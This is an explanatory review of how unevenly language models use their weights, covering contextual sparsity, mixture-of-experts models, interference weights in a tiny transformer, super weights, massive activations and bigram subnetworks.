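How much of the model a token uses varies with depth, and the pattern differs between models. Shrestha and colleagues found that an average token in OPT-66B activates under 1% of the neurons in the early layers and a larger share in deeper ones. Szatkowski and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B is sparsest in its earliest and latest layers and somewhat less sparse in the middle. LLaDA has the architecture of Llama 3 8B, but it fills in all the missing tokens of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

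Attention in the first layer is an exception to the general tolerance. It had the highest importance score across the models Shrestha and colleagues examined, so they never skipped heads there. Deleting the whole first layer also did the most damage in Lad and colleagues' layer-removal experiments.

How much of the model can be removed also depends on the kind of text or question. LLaDA-8B could lose 83% of its neuron outputs on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 51% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or blank refers to. Models tended to be able to lose more outputs on tests where they scored higher, though not reliably. A threshold that works on one set of texts may therefore remove too much on another, much as the choice of calibration text affects permanent pruning.

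Szatkowski and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The reasoning version was slightly more robust on school mathematics, but its score fell more sharply on a general-knowledge exam because higher sparsity made its answers longer and more of them ran past the length limit. The small set of neurons evidently did not reproduce the original computation closely, even where the final answer might have been right.

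Much less is known about how single tokens differ. The figures from Szatkowski and colleagues are averages over many tokens, and a model that can lose 74% of its neurons on average may need nearly all of them on a few. *BitSparse* also averages over many tokens in each batch of text. It found that the share of zeros in Nemotron-H-8B averaged 92.7% over 256 batches, with a minimum of 91.8%. Batches could be this similar even if single tokens differed widely. If 99 tokens in every 100 used 7% of the neurons and the last used 40%, the average would be 7.3%, and every batch would have about the same share of zeros.

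### Many tokens together

Computers usually process many texts at once in a batch, and they can skip an MLP neuron only if no token in the batch needs it. The share of neurons needed by at least one token shows how much overlap there is in the neurons that different tokens need. If every token needed the same 5% of the neurons, a batch of any size would need only that 5%, and one could delete the rest. If each token needed a random 5%, 16 tokens would together need 56% of the neurons, and 64 tokens would need 96%.

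In OPT-66B, Shrestha and colleagues found that the share of neurons used by at least one token in a batch quickly approaches the full model as the batch grows, except in the early layers, where it stays low even in large batches. Other tokens in the batch therefore use most of the neurons that any one token can do without. This is direct evidence that the neurons a single token doesn't need are not the ones that permanent pruning could remove.

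Liu and colleagues found that the number of neurons and heads in use grew more slowly than the batch size, and inferred that the model uses some parts far more often than others. This inference is weaker than it seems, because random sets also overlap more as the batch grows. In the example above, going from one token to 16 raises the combined share by a factor of 11, not 16. To show that some neurons are used especially often, one would have to compare the measured growth with the growth expected from random sets.

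Batch size doesn't affect the savings from running only some attention heads. Each text has its own stored keys and values, so the computer can run different heads for different texts without extra work. Shrestha and colleagues call head sparsity batch-invariant for this reason, though in their system two texts in the same batch may use entirely different heads.

### Models built to use few weights per token

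Mixture-of-experts models, such as gpt-oss-120b, are sparse by design. A small matrix called the router uses the token's current vector to score each of a layer's alternative MLPs, or experts. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores, so the others have no effect on that token in that layer.

Each token uses about 5% of the weights in Mistral Small 4 and the much larger Mistral Large 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* page lists 128 experts, four of which are active for each token, and 6 billion active weights out of 119 billion. For the 6 October 2026 preview of Large 4, Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026) cited technical documentation that listed 49 billion active weights out of 1.05 trillion. For the version released for download on 29 October, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* article and menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids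 de Large 4* both give 52 billion. Neither explains the change, though menow.fr mentions that Mistral had improved the model since the preview.

Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its roughly 1,050 billion weights, or 5%, for each token. This is more than the 3.1% that four experts out of 128 would suggest, because every token also passes through the attention blocks and one shared expert. The published numbers are consistent with roughly 1,030 billion weights in the experts the model chooses between and 20 billion that serve every token. Four of the 128 experts hold about 32 billion weights, and adding the 20 billion gives 52 billion.

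This 5% is a different kind of evidence from the 15% that Liu and colleagues found to be enough for OPT. Mistral's engineers chose the number of active experts before training, and training then adjusted all the weights to work under that limit. The result shows that a model can predict text well while using a twentieth of its weights at a time. A dense model runs all of its weights for every token, and this result can't show how many of them it relies on.

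OPT was trained without such a limit. All its heads and neurons ran during training, and the small sets emerged without anyone designing them. Finding these sets therefore reveals something about how computation is distributed in the trained model. However, the share of the model that a token needs depends on how much damage one accepts, because dropping a small output is usually an approximation. Leaving out an unselected expert is exact, because the intact model would not have run it either.

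Squared-ReLU models such as Nemotron-H-8B fall between the two. The designers chose a function that can output exact zeros, but training made about 93% of the activations zero.

The number of active weights in a mixture-of-experts model is also only an upper limit on what a token needs. Szatkowski and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of the 128 experts in each layer and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. The neurons inside the experts tolerated about as much sparsity as those in dense models, and some experts tolerated considerably more, so many of the neurons in the selected experts were contributing little.

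The model runs the same number of experts for every token, so the number of active weights is the same for easy and hard tokens. If Mistral had trained its model to use eight experts per token instead of four, the share of weights active for each token would have risen from about 5% to 8%, even though the text would have been no harder to predict.

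## How unequal are the effects of individual connections?

Pruning and contextual sparsity show how many weights a model can lose together, but not how widely the effects of single connections differ. A model might have a few essential connections and many useless ones, or its connections might range gradually from important to unimportant. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, investigated this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by scoring every connection in a very small transformer. They scored connections between units that a person can interpret, such as an input token and an output token, rather than the learned parameters themselves. The model has over a hundred times as many of these connections as learned parameters.

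### Superposition and virtual weights

A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A residual stream of 256 numbers can hold only 256 directions at right angles to each other, so if a model represents thousands of features there, their directions must overlap. This is called superposition.

When features overlap, so do the connections between them. If one unit adds a vector to the residual stream and a later unit takes a weighted sum of the stream, the strength of their direct connection is the dot product of that vector and the later unit's weights. This is called the virtual weight between the two units. For an input token and an output token, the virtual weight is the dot product of the input token's embedding and the output token's column of the unembedding matrix.

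For example, suppose three features share a stream of only two numbers. The best arrangement spaces their directions evenly, 120° apart. If each feature is read along the direction in which it was written, its virtual weight is 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. A circuit that only copied the features would need the 1s and 0 everywhere else. The six weights of −0.5 are side effects of the lack of space. They do no harm when one feature is active alone, because a ReLU turns the two negative results into zero. But when two features are active together, each reduces the other from 1 to 0.5.

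Virtual weights like these are called interference weights. They exist because features overlap, and they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them. Each feature only has to reach its own output, so the useful connections are known in advance. When they trained two such networks from different random starts, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the strengths of the remaining connections were unrelated between the two. In another network, which had to carry out a more complicated set of connections, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

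They also discuss defining interference as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. By that definition, a weight of 0.7 that should be 1 is partly useful and partly interference. Turner and colleagues use the first definition, which classifies whole weights by their effect on the loss and doesn't require knowing the ideal values.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

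Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 98 million tokens of English and computer code. It has four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has about 2.9 million parameters, all but 0.79 million of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices. The model has no rescaling step, so each route through it that bypasses the nonlinear functions is a fixed product of matrices.

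Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues described the MLP with a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has 4,096 features, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Chinese text. Its predictions are imperfect, so they added the remaining error back at every token without scoring it. This makes the expanded model's outputs exactly the same as the original's.

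This expanded model has 5,120 input units, one for each of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. The number of units at each end determines the number of connections.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to output token, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Transcoder feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 21.0 million |
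| Input to transcoder feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting how much each head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million. These numbers aren't independent, because they all come from multiplying a few much smaller matrices. The expansion lists each unit's effect on each of the others separately, but adds no information to the model.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

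The first score, effectiveness, estimates how much a connection changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the connection, using the same kind of second-order expansion as Optimal Brain Damage:

effectiveness = ½ · average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the connection adds to each logit on a given token, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts, weighted by each output token's probability p. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

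When its source is present, a direct connection to a single output token adds its weight w to that token's logit. The variance is w² · p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and the connection's effectiveness on that input is half the variance. A connection of 0.2 to a token with a probability of 0.3 therefore has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.04 × 0.21, or 0.0042 nats. A connection of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002 nats. The second connection is ten times as strong but has about 2,100 times less effect, because a tiny probability is still tiny after it is multiplied several times. The score is also lower if the source is rare, since the average includes the tokens on which it is absent.

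Some connections work by keeping a transcoder feature switched off. A score based on the feature's current slope would assign these connections zero, since a feature that is off doesn't respond to small changes. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the feature's value without the connection and checking whether it switches on.

The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when one connection is removed. A positive score means that the connection improves predictions, and a negative one means that it makes them worse. If a connection adds c to the logit of a token with probability p, removing it changes the loss by

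ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)), plus c if that token is the correct one

With c = 1 and p = 0.3, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 nats when it isn't. The connection therefore helps on average if the token is correct more than 21% of the time.

Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million connections on 537 million tokens. They could compute helpfulness with little compute for connections that lead straight to the output, but each of the others needed a separate ablation. For the model as a whole, they tested random samples of connections on a billion tokens.

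### A large connection that only does harm

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

This connection can't be something the model usefully learned. Whenever "IN" appears, lowering the logit of "utions" would slightly reduce the loss, because "utions" is never the correct next token. If training could adjust this connection by itself, it would only ever reduce it. But the connection is the product of two vectors of 256 numbers that also determine how "IN" acts on every other token and how every other unit acts on "utions", so its large value is a by-product of fitting those other connections.

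The harm is small because other parts of the model keep "utions" improbable. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the next few were also plausible capital-letter continuations.

The largest connections are helpful for some features but not for others. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections, all helpful, lead to an East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest connections from a feature for French word endings lead to pieces of Arabic script, and these connections are ineffective and harmful. Sorting that feature's connections by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic pieces down the list but leaves some harmful connections high up,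 mixed with helpful ones.

Another feature is active mainly at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they explain little about when the feature is active. Position also affects the feature through the attention heads, in nearly the opposite way. Across 271 stretches of text, each rise of 1 in one of these two inputs went with a fall of 0.993 in the other, so their sum hardly varied. The most effective inputs come from the line-break token and other spacing tokens. The connections from the other spacing tokens are strongly negative and stop the feature from switching on in the wrong place. The connection from the line-break token is small, so someone ranking the inputs by size would miss it.

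### The spread of effects

The 4,096 direct connections from "IN" to the output tokens vary much more in effectiveness than in size. Their sizes roughly follow a bell curve, and the median size is about a third of the largest. Their effectiveness ranges over ten orders of magnitude, and the median is one ten-thousandth of the largest.

Differences in size explain little of that gap, because a connection a third as large is a ninth as effective, all else being equal. These connections also share a source, so they are all present equally often. Most of the gap must therefore come from the probabilities of the output tokens, since only a few are plausible after "IN" and thousands almost never are.

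The distribution of effects has one broad peak, with no gap between effective and ineffective connections, and is again close to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Where to draw the line between the two groups therefore depends on how much damage is acceptable.

The distribution is very uneven across the whole model too. About 16 million of the 331 million virtual weights, or 5%, had no effect on any of the 537 million tokens. The scores of all the weights add up to 5.21 nats, an average of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight. But 85% of the weights score below 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, a twentieth of the average. Turner and colleagues' reported cut-off values imply that these 85% together hold at most 1% of the total effectiveness.

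To compare effectiveness with helpfulness, they sampled 1,111 connections from the whole range of effectiveness and removed them one at a time. Removing the least effective connections had almost no influence on the loss. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful connections, and the top contained only helpful ones. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The pressure from training to correct a harmful connection is strong if the connection often changes the predictions and very weak if it rarely does.

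### Removing connections together

These scores measure the effect of removing one connection at a time. Turner and colleagues also removed many connections at once, starting with those that had the smallest effects, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring.

| Share removed | Highest effectiveness among those removed (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00015 |
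| 70% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 |
| 85% | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.070 |

The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38 nats, or a perplexity of 29.4. Removing 70% of the connections raises perplexity to 29.7, and removing 85% raises it to 31.5. Removing 99%, which leaves about as many connections as the original transformer has parameters, badly damages the model. Removing the smallest connections first does much worse at every level of sparsity.

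The table also allows a rough test of whether individual effects add up. The effectiveness scores of the lowest 85% sum to at most 0.052 nats, while removing them all raised the loss by 0.070. The two figures measure slightly different things, but joint removal seems to do somewhat more damage than the sum of the separate scores. The gap isn't vast, which suggests that the errors mostly have random signs.

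Judging connections by whether they help appears to leave far fewer that could be removed. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, removing a single one raised the average loss in 47.6% of cases. About 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful on average. Keeping every helpful connection would mean keeping nearly half of the total, or about 158 million.

But 47.6% is a poor measure of how many connections the model needs, because a connection with no real average effect still has roughly an even chance of a positive result in a finite test. Turner and colleagues allowed for this by counting only connections whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which still left tens of percent of the connections. Most of these effects are tiny, though. Helpful connections in the sample only slightly outnumber harmful ones, but their total effect is 13 times as large.

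The helpful effects are also concentrated in a small fraction of connections. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of connections could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% could account for 99%. The smaller set would contain about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer.

Keeping 90% of the helpfulness would still leave a noticeably worse model. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, so the model's loss of 3.38 is an improvement of 4.94. If the single effects added up to that improvement, losing a tenth of it would increase the loss by about 0.5 nats and raise perplexity from 29 to about 48. Losing 1% would increase the loss by 0.05 nats, which is close to the 0.07 measured when Turner and colleagues kept the most effective 15%. The two approaches therefore roughly agree. A small share of the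 connections provides most of the improvement, but matching the original model closely takes more than a tenth of them.

All these scores are averages over ordinary text, so a connection from a rare token may score close to zero even if it matters whenever that token appears. Interference weights may also matter more on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

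### What limits the result

One cannot set a virtual weight to zero directly, because it is not itself a parameter. To remove the direct connection from "IN" to "utions" in the original transformer, one would have to change either the embedding of "IN", which would disturb every effect of "IN", or the unembedding column of "utions", which would disturb every prediction of "utions". Removing 70% of the virtual weights is therefore not comparable to pruning 70% of a model's parameters. It leaves about 99 million connections, 34 times as many as the transformer has parameters.

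The figures also depend on the units chosen. Suppose 100 tokens that end a word each raise the logits of the same 100 tokens that begin one. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 connections, but adding one unit for "the word has ended" reduces that to 200. Turner and colleagues suspect that different units of this kind would give a sparser description of their model, and that scoring the existing connections better would not help much. Some of their transcoder features also respond to several things.

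The transformer is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. It has no later layers that could compensate for a missing connection, as heads in larger models do. There is some sign of idle connections in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turner and colleagues report that many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they join were never active together. Nobody had measured whether those weights affected the loss, and calculating helpfulness for every connection in a model that size would take far too much compute.

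### Evidence from ordinary parameters

Ordinary parameters also differ greatly in how strongly they affect a model's predictions. A parameter's Fisher information measures how much a small change in it alters the output probabilities. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) shows that on a single token it equals the variance, across possible next tokens, of how fast each logit changes with the parameter, which is the same form as effectiveness. After "She drank a cup of", a parameter that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally has low Fisher information, because it does not change their relative probabilities.

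Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found Fisher information is concentrated in a small fraction of a language model's parameters. They tested how useful that fraction is by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems. Training only the 0.1% of parameters with the highest Fisher values gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training random sets of the same size did much worse.

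These results concern small changes. A parameter with high Fisher information can still be harmless to remove if it is already close to zero, which is why Optimal Brain Damage also uses the parameter's value.

*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how unevenly Fisher information is distributed in Llama-2-7B. It divides the model into blocks of weights, averages the Fisher information in each, and compares the resulting ranking of blocks with a different ranking. Only 16% to 24% of the blocks in the top tenth of the other ranking were also in the top tenth by Fisher information, yet the other ranking's top tenth held 80% as much Fisher information as the Fisher ranking's. This suggests that a few blocks have very large values and that both rankings place them in the top tenth. Averaging over blocks hides any differences between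 the weights inside them.

Researchers have also studied the curvature of the loss in different directions, each of which can involve changing many weights at once. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* that trained networks have a few directions of high curvature and a great many with almost none, and that the curvatures follow a power law. These curvatures do not describe single weights, although their distribution resembles the distribution of effectiveness. For example, if a loss depends only on the sum of two weights, it has no curvature in the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally, but removing either weight alone changes the sum and can raise the loss.

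Flat directions also contribute to a model's performance. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited MLP matrices in only three layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. They kept the most curved directions, which made up an estimated 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is a 0.18-nat increase in loss.

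The interactions between weights are also large. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured them in a Qwen model with about 0.6 billion weights. They calculated how the slopes of the loss in one layer respond to a small random change in all the model's weights, and how they respond when only that layer's weights change. If layers didn't interact, the two responses would be the same. On average, the difference between them was 94% as large as the full response, and their cosine similarity was 0.31. Each of the 28 layers can interact with 27 others, so many weak interactions can together outweigh a layer's own curvature.

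*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) examined four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights and found that compressing strongly coupled layers together did more damage than the total damage from compressing each one alone.

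## Which few weights can the model not do without?

Nearly every connection in the tiny transformer had a very small effect when removed alone, but in some large models, removing one particular weight ruins almost every prediction. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, and they found one among the roughly 7 billion weights of LLaMA-7B. It lies in the third layer and sets how strongly one MLP neuron adds to one of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream.

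For comparison, they also removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |

Zeroing the super weight raised the average loss on WikiText-2 by 5.36 nats, while zeroing the 7,000 others together raised it by 0.07. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

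Since size alone doesn't identify a super weight, Yu and colleagues look for spikes in the activations. They run a single prompt through the model and record the largest values entering and leaving W_out in each layer. If both spike in the same layer, one neuron has a huge value and one number in the stream receives a huge addition, and the weight connecting the two is the candidate. They zero it and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. They found between one and six super weights in each model they list. They say super weights always lie in an early layer, but they list one in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 layers.

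Pruning methods that take inputs into account, such as Wanda, normally keep these weights, because both the weights and their inputs are large. Deleting a random half of LLaMA-7B's weights, by contrast, would remove the super weight half the time, and that loss alone would be enough to ruin the model.

### How common are super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the ablation on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and it was too large to compute in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Such a test only requires a model to rank a few given answers,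 which it may still do sensibly when it can no longer write.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in the W_out matrices, with no measurable effect. This confirms that a model can do without a large weight, but it doesn't show that these models lack super weights, because the researchers chose the weights by size without considering activation spikes. One of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, does have the kind of spike that super weights produce.

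A spike doesn't prove that a weight is essential either. In an informal company post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found spikes in every mixture-of-experts model tested, but zeroing the weights behind them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Its super weights lie in three experts that, according to Wesel, researchers had already found essential. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes such experts as few in number but common in openly available models. Wesel suggests that spreading tokens evenly over the experts usually keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, but this is a guess based on a handful of models.

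### How one weight produces a massive activation

The spikes are part of a wider phenomenon called massive activations. At a few tokens, a few numbers in the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times their usual size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear within one layer instead of building up gradually.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in one MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is number 894 of the 2,048 that enter the second layer's MLP. In one test with five random tokens, it was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.03 for the other four. The first token's other inputs all had absolute values below 2.

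A gated neuron can turn this moderate difference into a much larger one. Suppose the number is x, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight g in its gate and a weight u in its second sum. If we ignore the other inputs, the neuron's value is SiLU(gx) · ux. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers, so when gx is large and positive, the value is about gu·x². If this approximation held at both values, raising x from 1.03 to 8.8 would multiply the neuron's value by 73. The real factor is larger because SiLU shrinks small positive numbers.

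Mao and colleagues calculated how strongly each of the layer's 8,192 neurons contributes to the output when number 894 is very large. One neuron accounted for 99.98% of the sum of the squared contributions. Its row of W_out contains a few weights far larger than the rest, so the MLP's output also has a few very large values, reaching about 400. Super weights also connect a neuron with a very large value to the number in the stream that spikes.

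To check that number 894 was the cause, they fed the MLP random inputs and moved the largest input to different positions. Massive activations appeared when it was in position 894 but not in either of the two other positions tested.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) had already described this squaring in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, assuming that SiLU leaves the relevant sums nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that this assumption roughly held in only one of their six models. Their own account doesn't need it, because a neuron whose gate is strongly negative contributes almost nothing.

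The first token of a text nearly always triggers the process. It can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies a fixed matrix to it, whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven models and found that over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop them later in a text. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, report that these later tokens reach their large values in a different way from the first token.

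The massive activation stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, which typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries. A few late layers then cancel it by adding values of nearly equal size and opposite sign. Zeroing LLaMA-7B's super weight shrinks the activation by 75%, so this one weight supplies most of it.

### How later layers come to depend on it

Because every block rescales its input, one huge number affects all the others. Suppose a stream has 4,095 numbers of size 1 and one of size 1,000. Rescaling it to a length of 64 turns the 1,000 into 63.9 and each 1 into 0.064. If the large number falls to 250, rescaling still turns it into 62.0, but each 1 becomes 0.25, nearly four times its previous rescaled value.

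While the massive activation is in place, the first token's rescaled vector is therefore almost the same in every text, and many heads rely on this. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the head can then attend mainly to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the value vectors of sink tokens are small, so the head adds little to the stream.

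Yu and colleagues expected the attention sinks to disappear when the super weight was removed, but they persisted. In Qwen3-MoE, however, Wesel found that attention to the first token fell. The example above may explain why the sinks persisted in the first case. After a 75% cut, the first token's vector still points within about 15° of the massive activation's direction, which may be close enough for the heads to keep attending to that token. If so, the outcome could depend on how much of the activation survives in each model.

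### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied extreme values that occur on most inputs instead of at a few tokens. They ran 50,000 passages through each model, ranked all the values in its last layer by size, and called a dimension an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. They then set these dimensions to zero and measured how often the model's top choice was the correct next token.

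| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. But this control doesn't match the size of the disturbance, because an outlier dimension is usually far from zero, so zeroing it changes the output much more than zeroing a typical one. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from spoofing, in which the abnormal value disrupts later layers, rather than from losing the information in those dimensions. Replacing each dimension with its average would be a fairer test.

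In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the logits of common tokens such as "the" and "in". Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions, which together add about as much to the logits of the tokens they promote as the other 5,084 dimensions do. When a rarer word fits the context, the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers. Without its outlier dimensions, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens across the passages instead of 7,504. With only the outlier dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens, often "the" or "a", and was still right 4.7% of the time.

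Removing the outlier dimensions barely changed OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In OPT-13B, these dimensions' contributions to the favoured token cancel out. Stable-12B lost the most accuracy, but it predicted far fewer different tokens after the removal, so a preference for common words can't explain its decline.

### Bigram subnetworks

A bigram prediction of the next token is based only on the current token. For example, "York" is likely after "New", regardless of the earlier tokens. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) left the embeddings and rescaling steps unchanged and looked for small sets of the other weights that make such predictions when the rest are set to zero.

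They gave each weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and trained these values while the weights stayed fixed. The training loss penalized the masked model for predictions far from the true bigram probabilities and for keeping weights. As training went on, they steepened the function that produces the mask values, which pushed each value towards 0 or 1.

In models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, the loss of each model's best subnetwork on each token correlated at least 0.96 with the loss of real bigram predictions, which use only the current token. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with fewer than 2 million weights, 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, already reached 0.959. The full model's correlation is only 0.632, because it also uses earlier tokens.

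When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork from the full model, the loss rose sharply and the model repeated a single frequent token. Removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each part of the model had almost no effect. They also trained a mask to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia-1B, this second subnetwork was over five times as large as the bigram subnetwork, but removing it did about as much damage. It contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, 15 times as many as expected by chance.

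The first layer's MLP contains the largest share of the bigram weights, which is consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting the first layer severely damages the model. The bigram weights are essential as a group, but any one of them may matter little alone, unlike a super weight.

### Does a super weight store content or set a scale?

A weight that stored one fact would matter mainly for text about that fact. Zeroing a super weight damages almost everything, so it must supply something that nearly all predictions use. This could still be stored information. The bigram subnetwork, for example, holds information about which tokens follow which, and nearly every prediction uses it.

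The better argument that a super weight sets a scale or a default is that its activation hardly varies with the text, so it can carry little information about it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters, in effect constants that the model computes. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in gpt-oss, where each attention head has a learned constant that absorbs unneeded attention. The exact size of a super weight may not matter much. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the one in LLaMA-7B, average accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51%, although they chose the scaling factor using the same tests.

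Qiu and colleagues found further evidence in numbers in the stream that are large at most tokens. These numbers lengthen the vector, so the rescaling step shrinks everything else. The model then multiplies each number by a learned factor, which averages about 1 but can be as low as 0.006 for the large numbers, so they contribute little themselves. When Qiu and colleagues capped all activations at 100 while training an ordinary 2-billion-weight model, training failed. When they gave the model learned gates to do the rescaling directly, the large numbers shrank and the loss fell slightly.

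A model trained differently can also do without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch, adding a second rescaling step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. The two groups got different results when they replaced the rescaling step with a function that treats each number separately. Perplexity stayed about the same in one study, but the loss rose by 0.26 nats in the other, where the ordinary model was trained at a much higher learning rate that was too high for the altered one.

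The massive activation explains only part of the damage, though. Yu and colleagues zeroed LLaMA-7B's super weight but restored the activation to its original value. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss. But perplexity on WikiText-2 fell only from 1,211 to 721, which reverses 10% of the increase in loss, measured in nats. Even the 42% may be too high, because two of the seven test scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place while the other five remain far below, which looks like a copying error. Without those two, the recovery is 31%. The super weight also acts on every other token, and if some of those tokens had massive activations of their own, restoring a single value would not repair those activations.

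Yu and colleagues also conclude that super weights suppress common words, because zeroing LLaMA-7B's super weight made "the" about twice as probable and a comma ten times as probable. But a model that can no longer use context would probably predict common tokens anyway, as happened when Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork.

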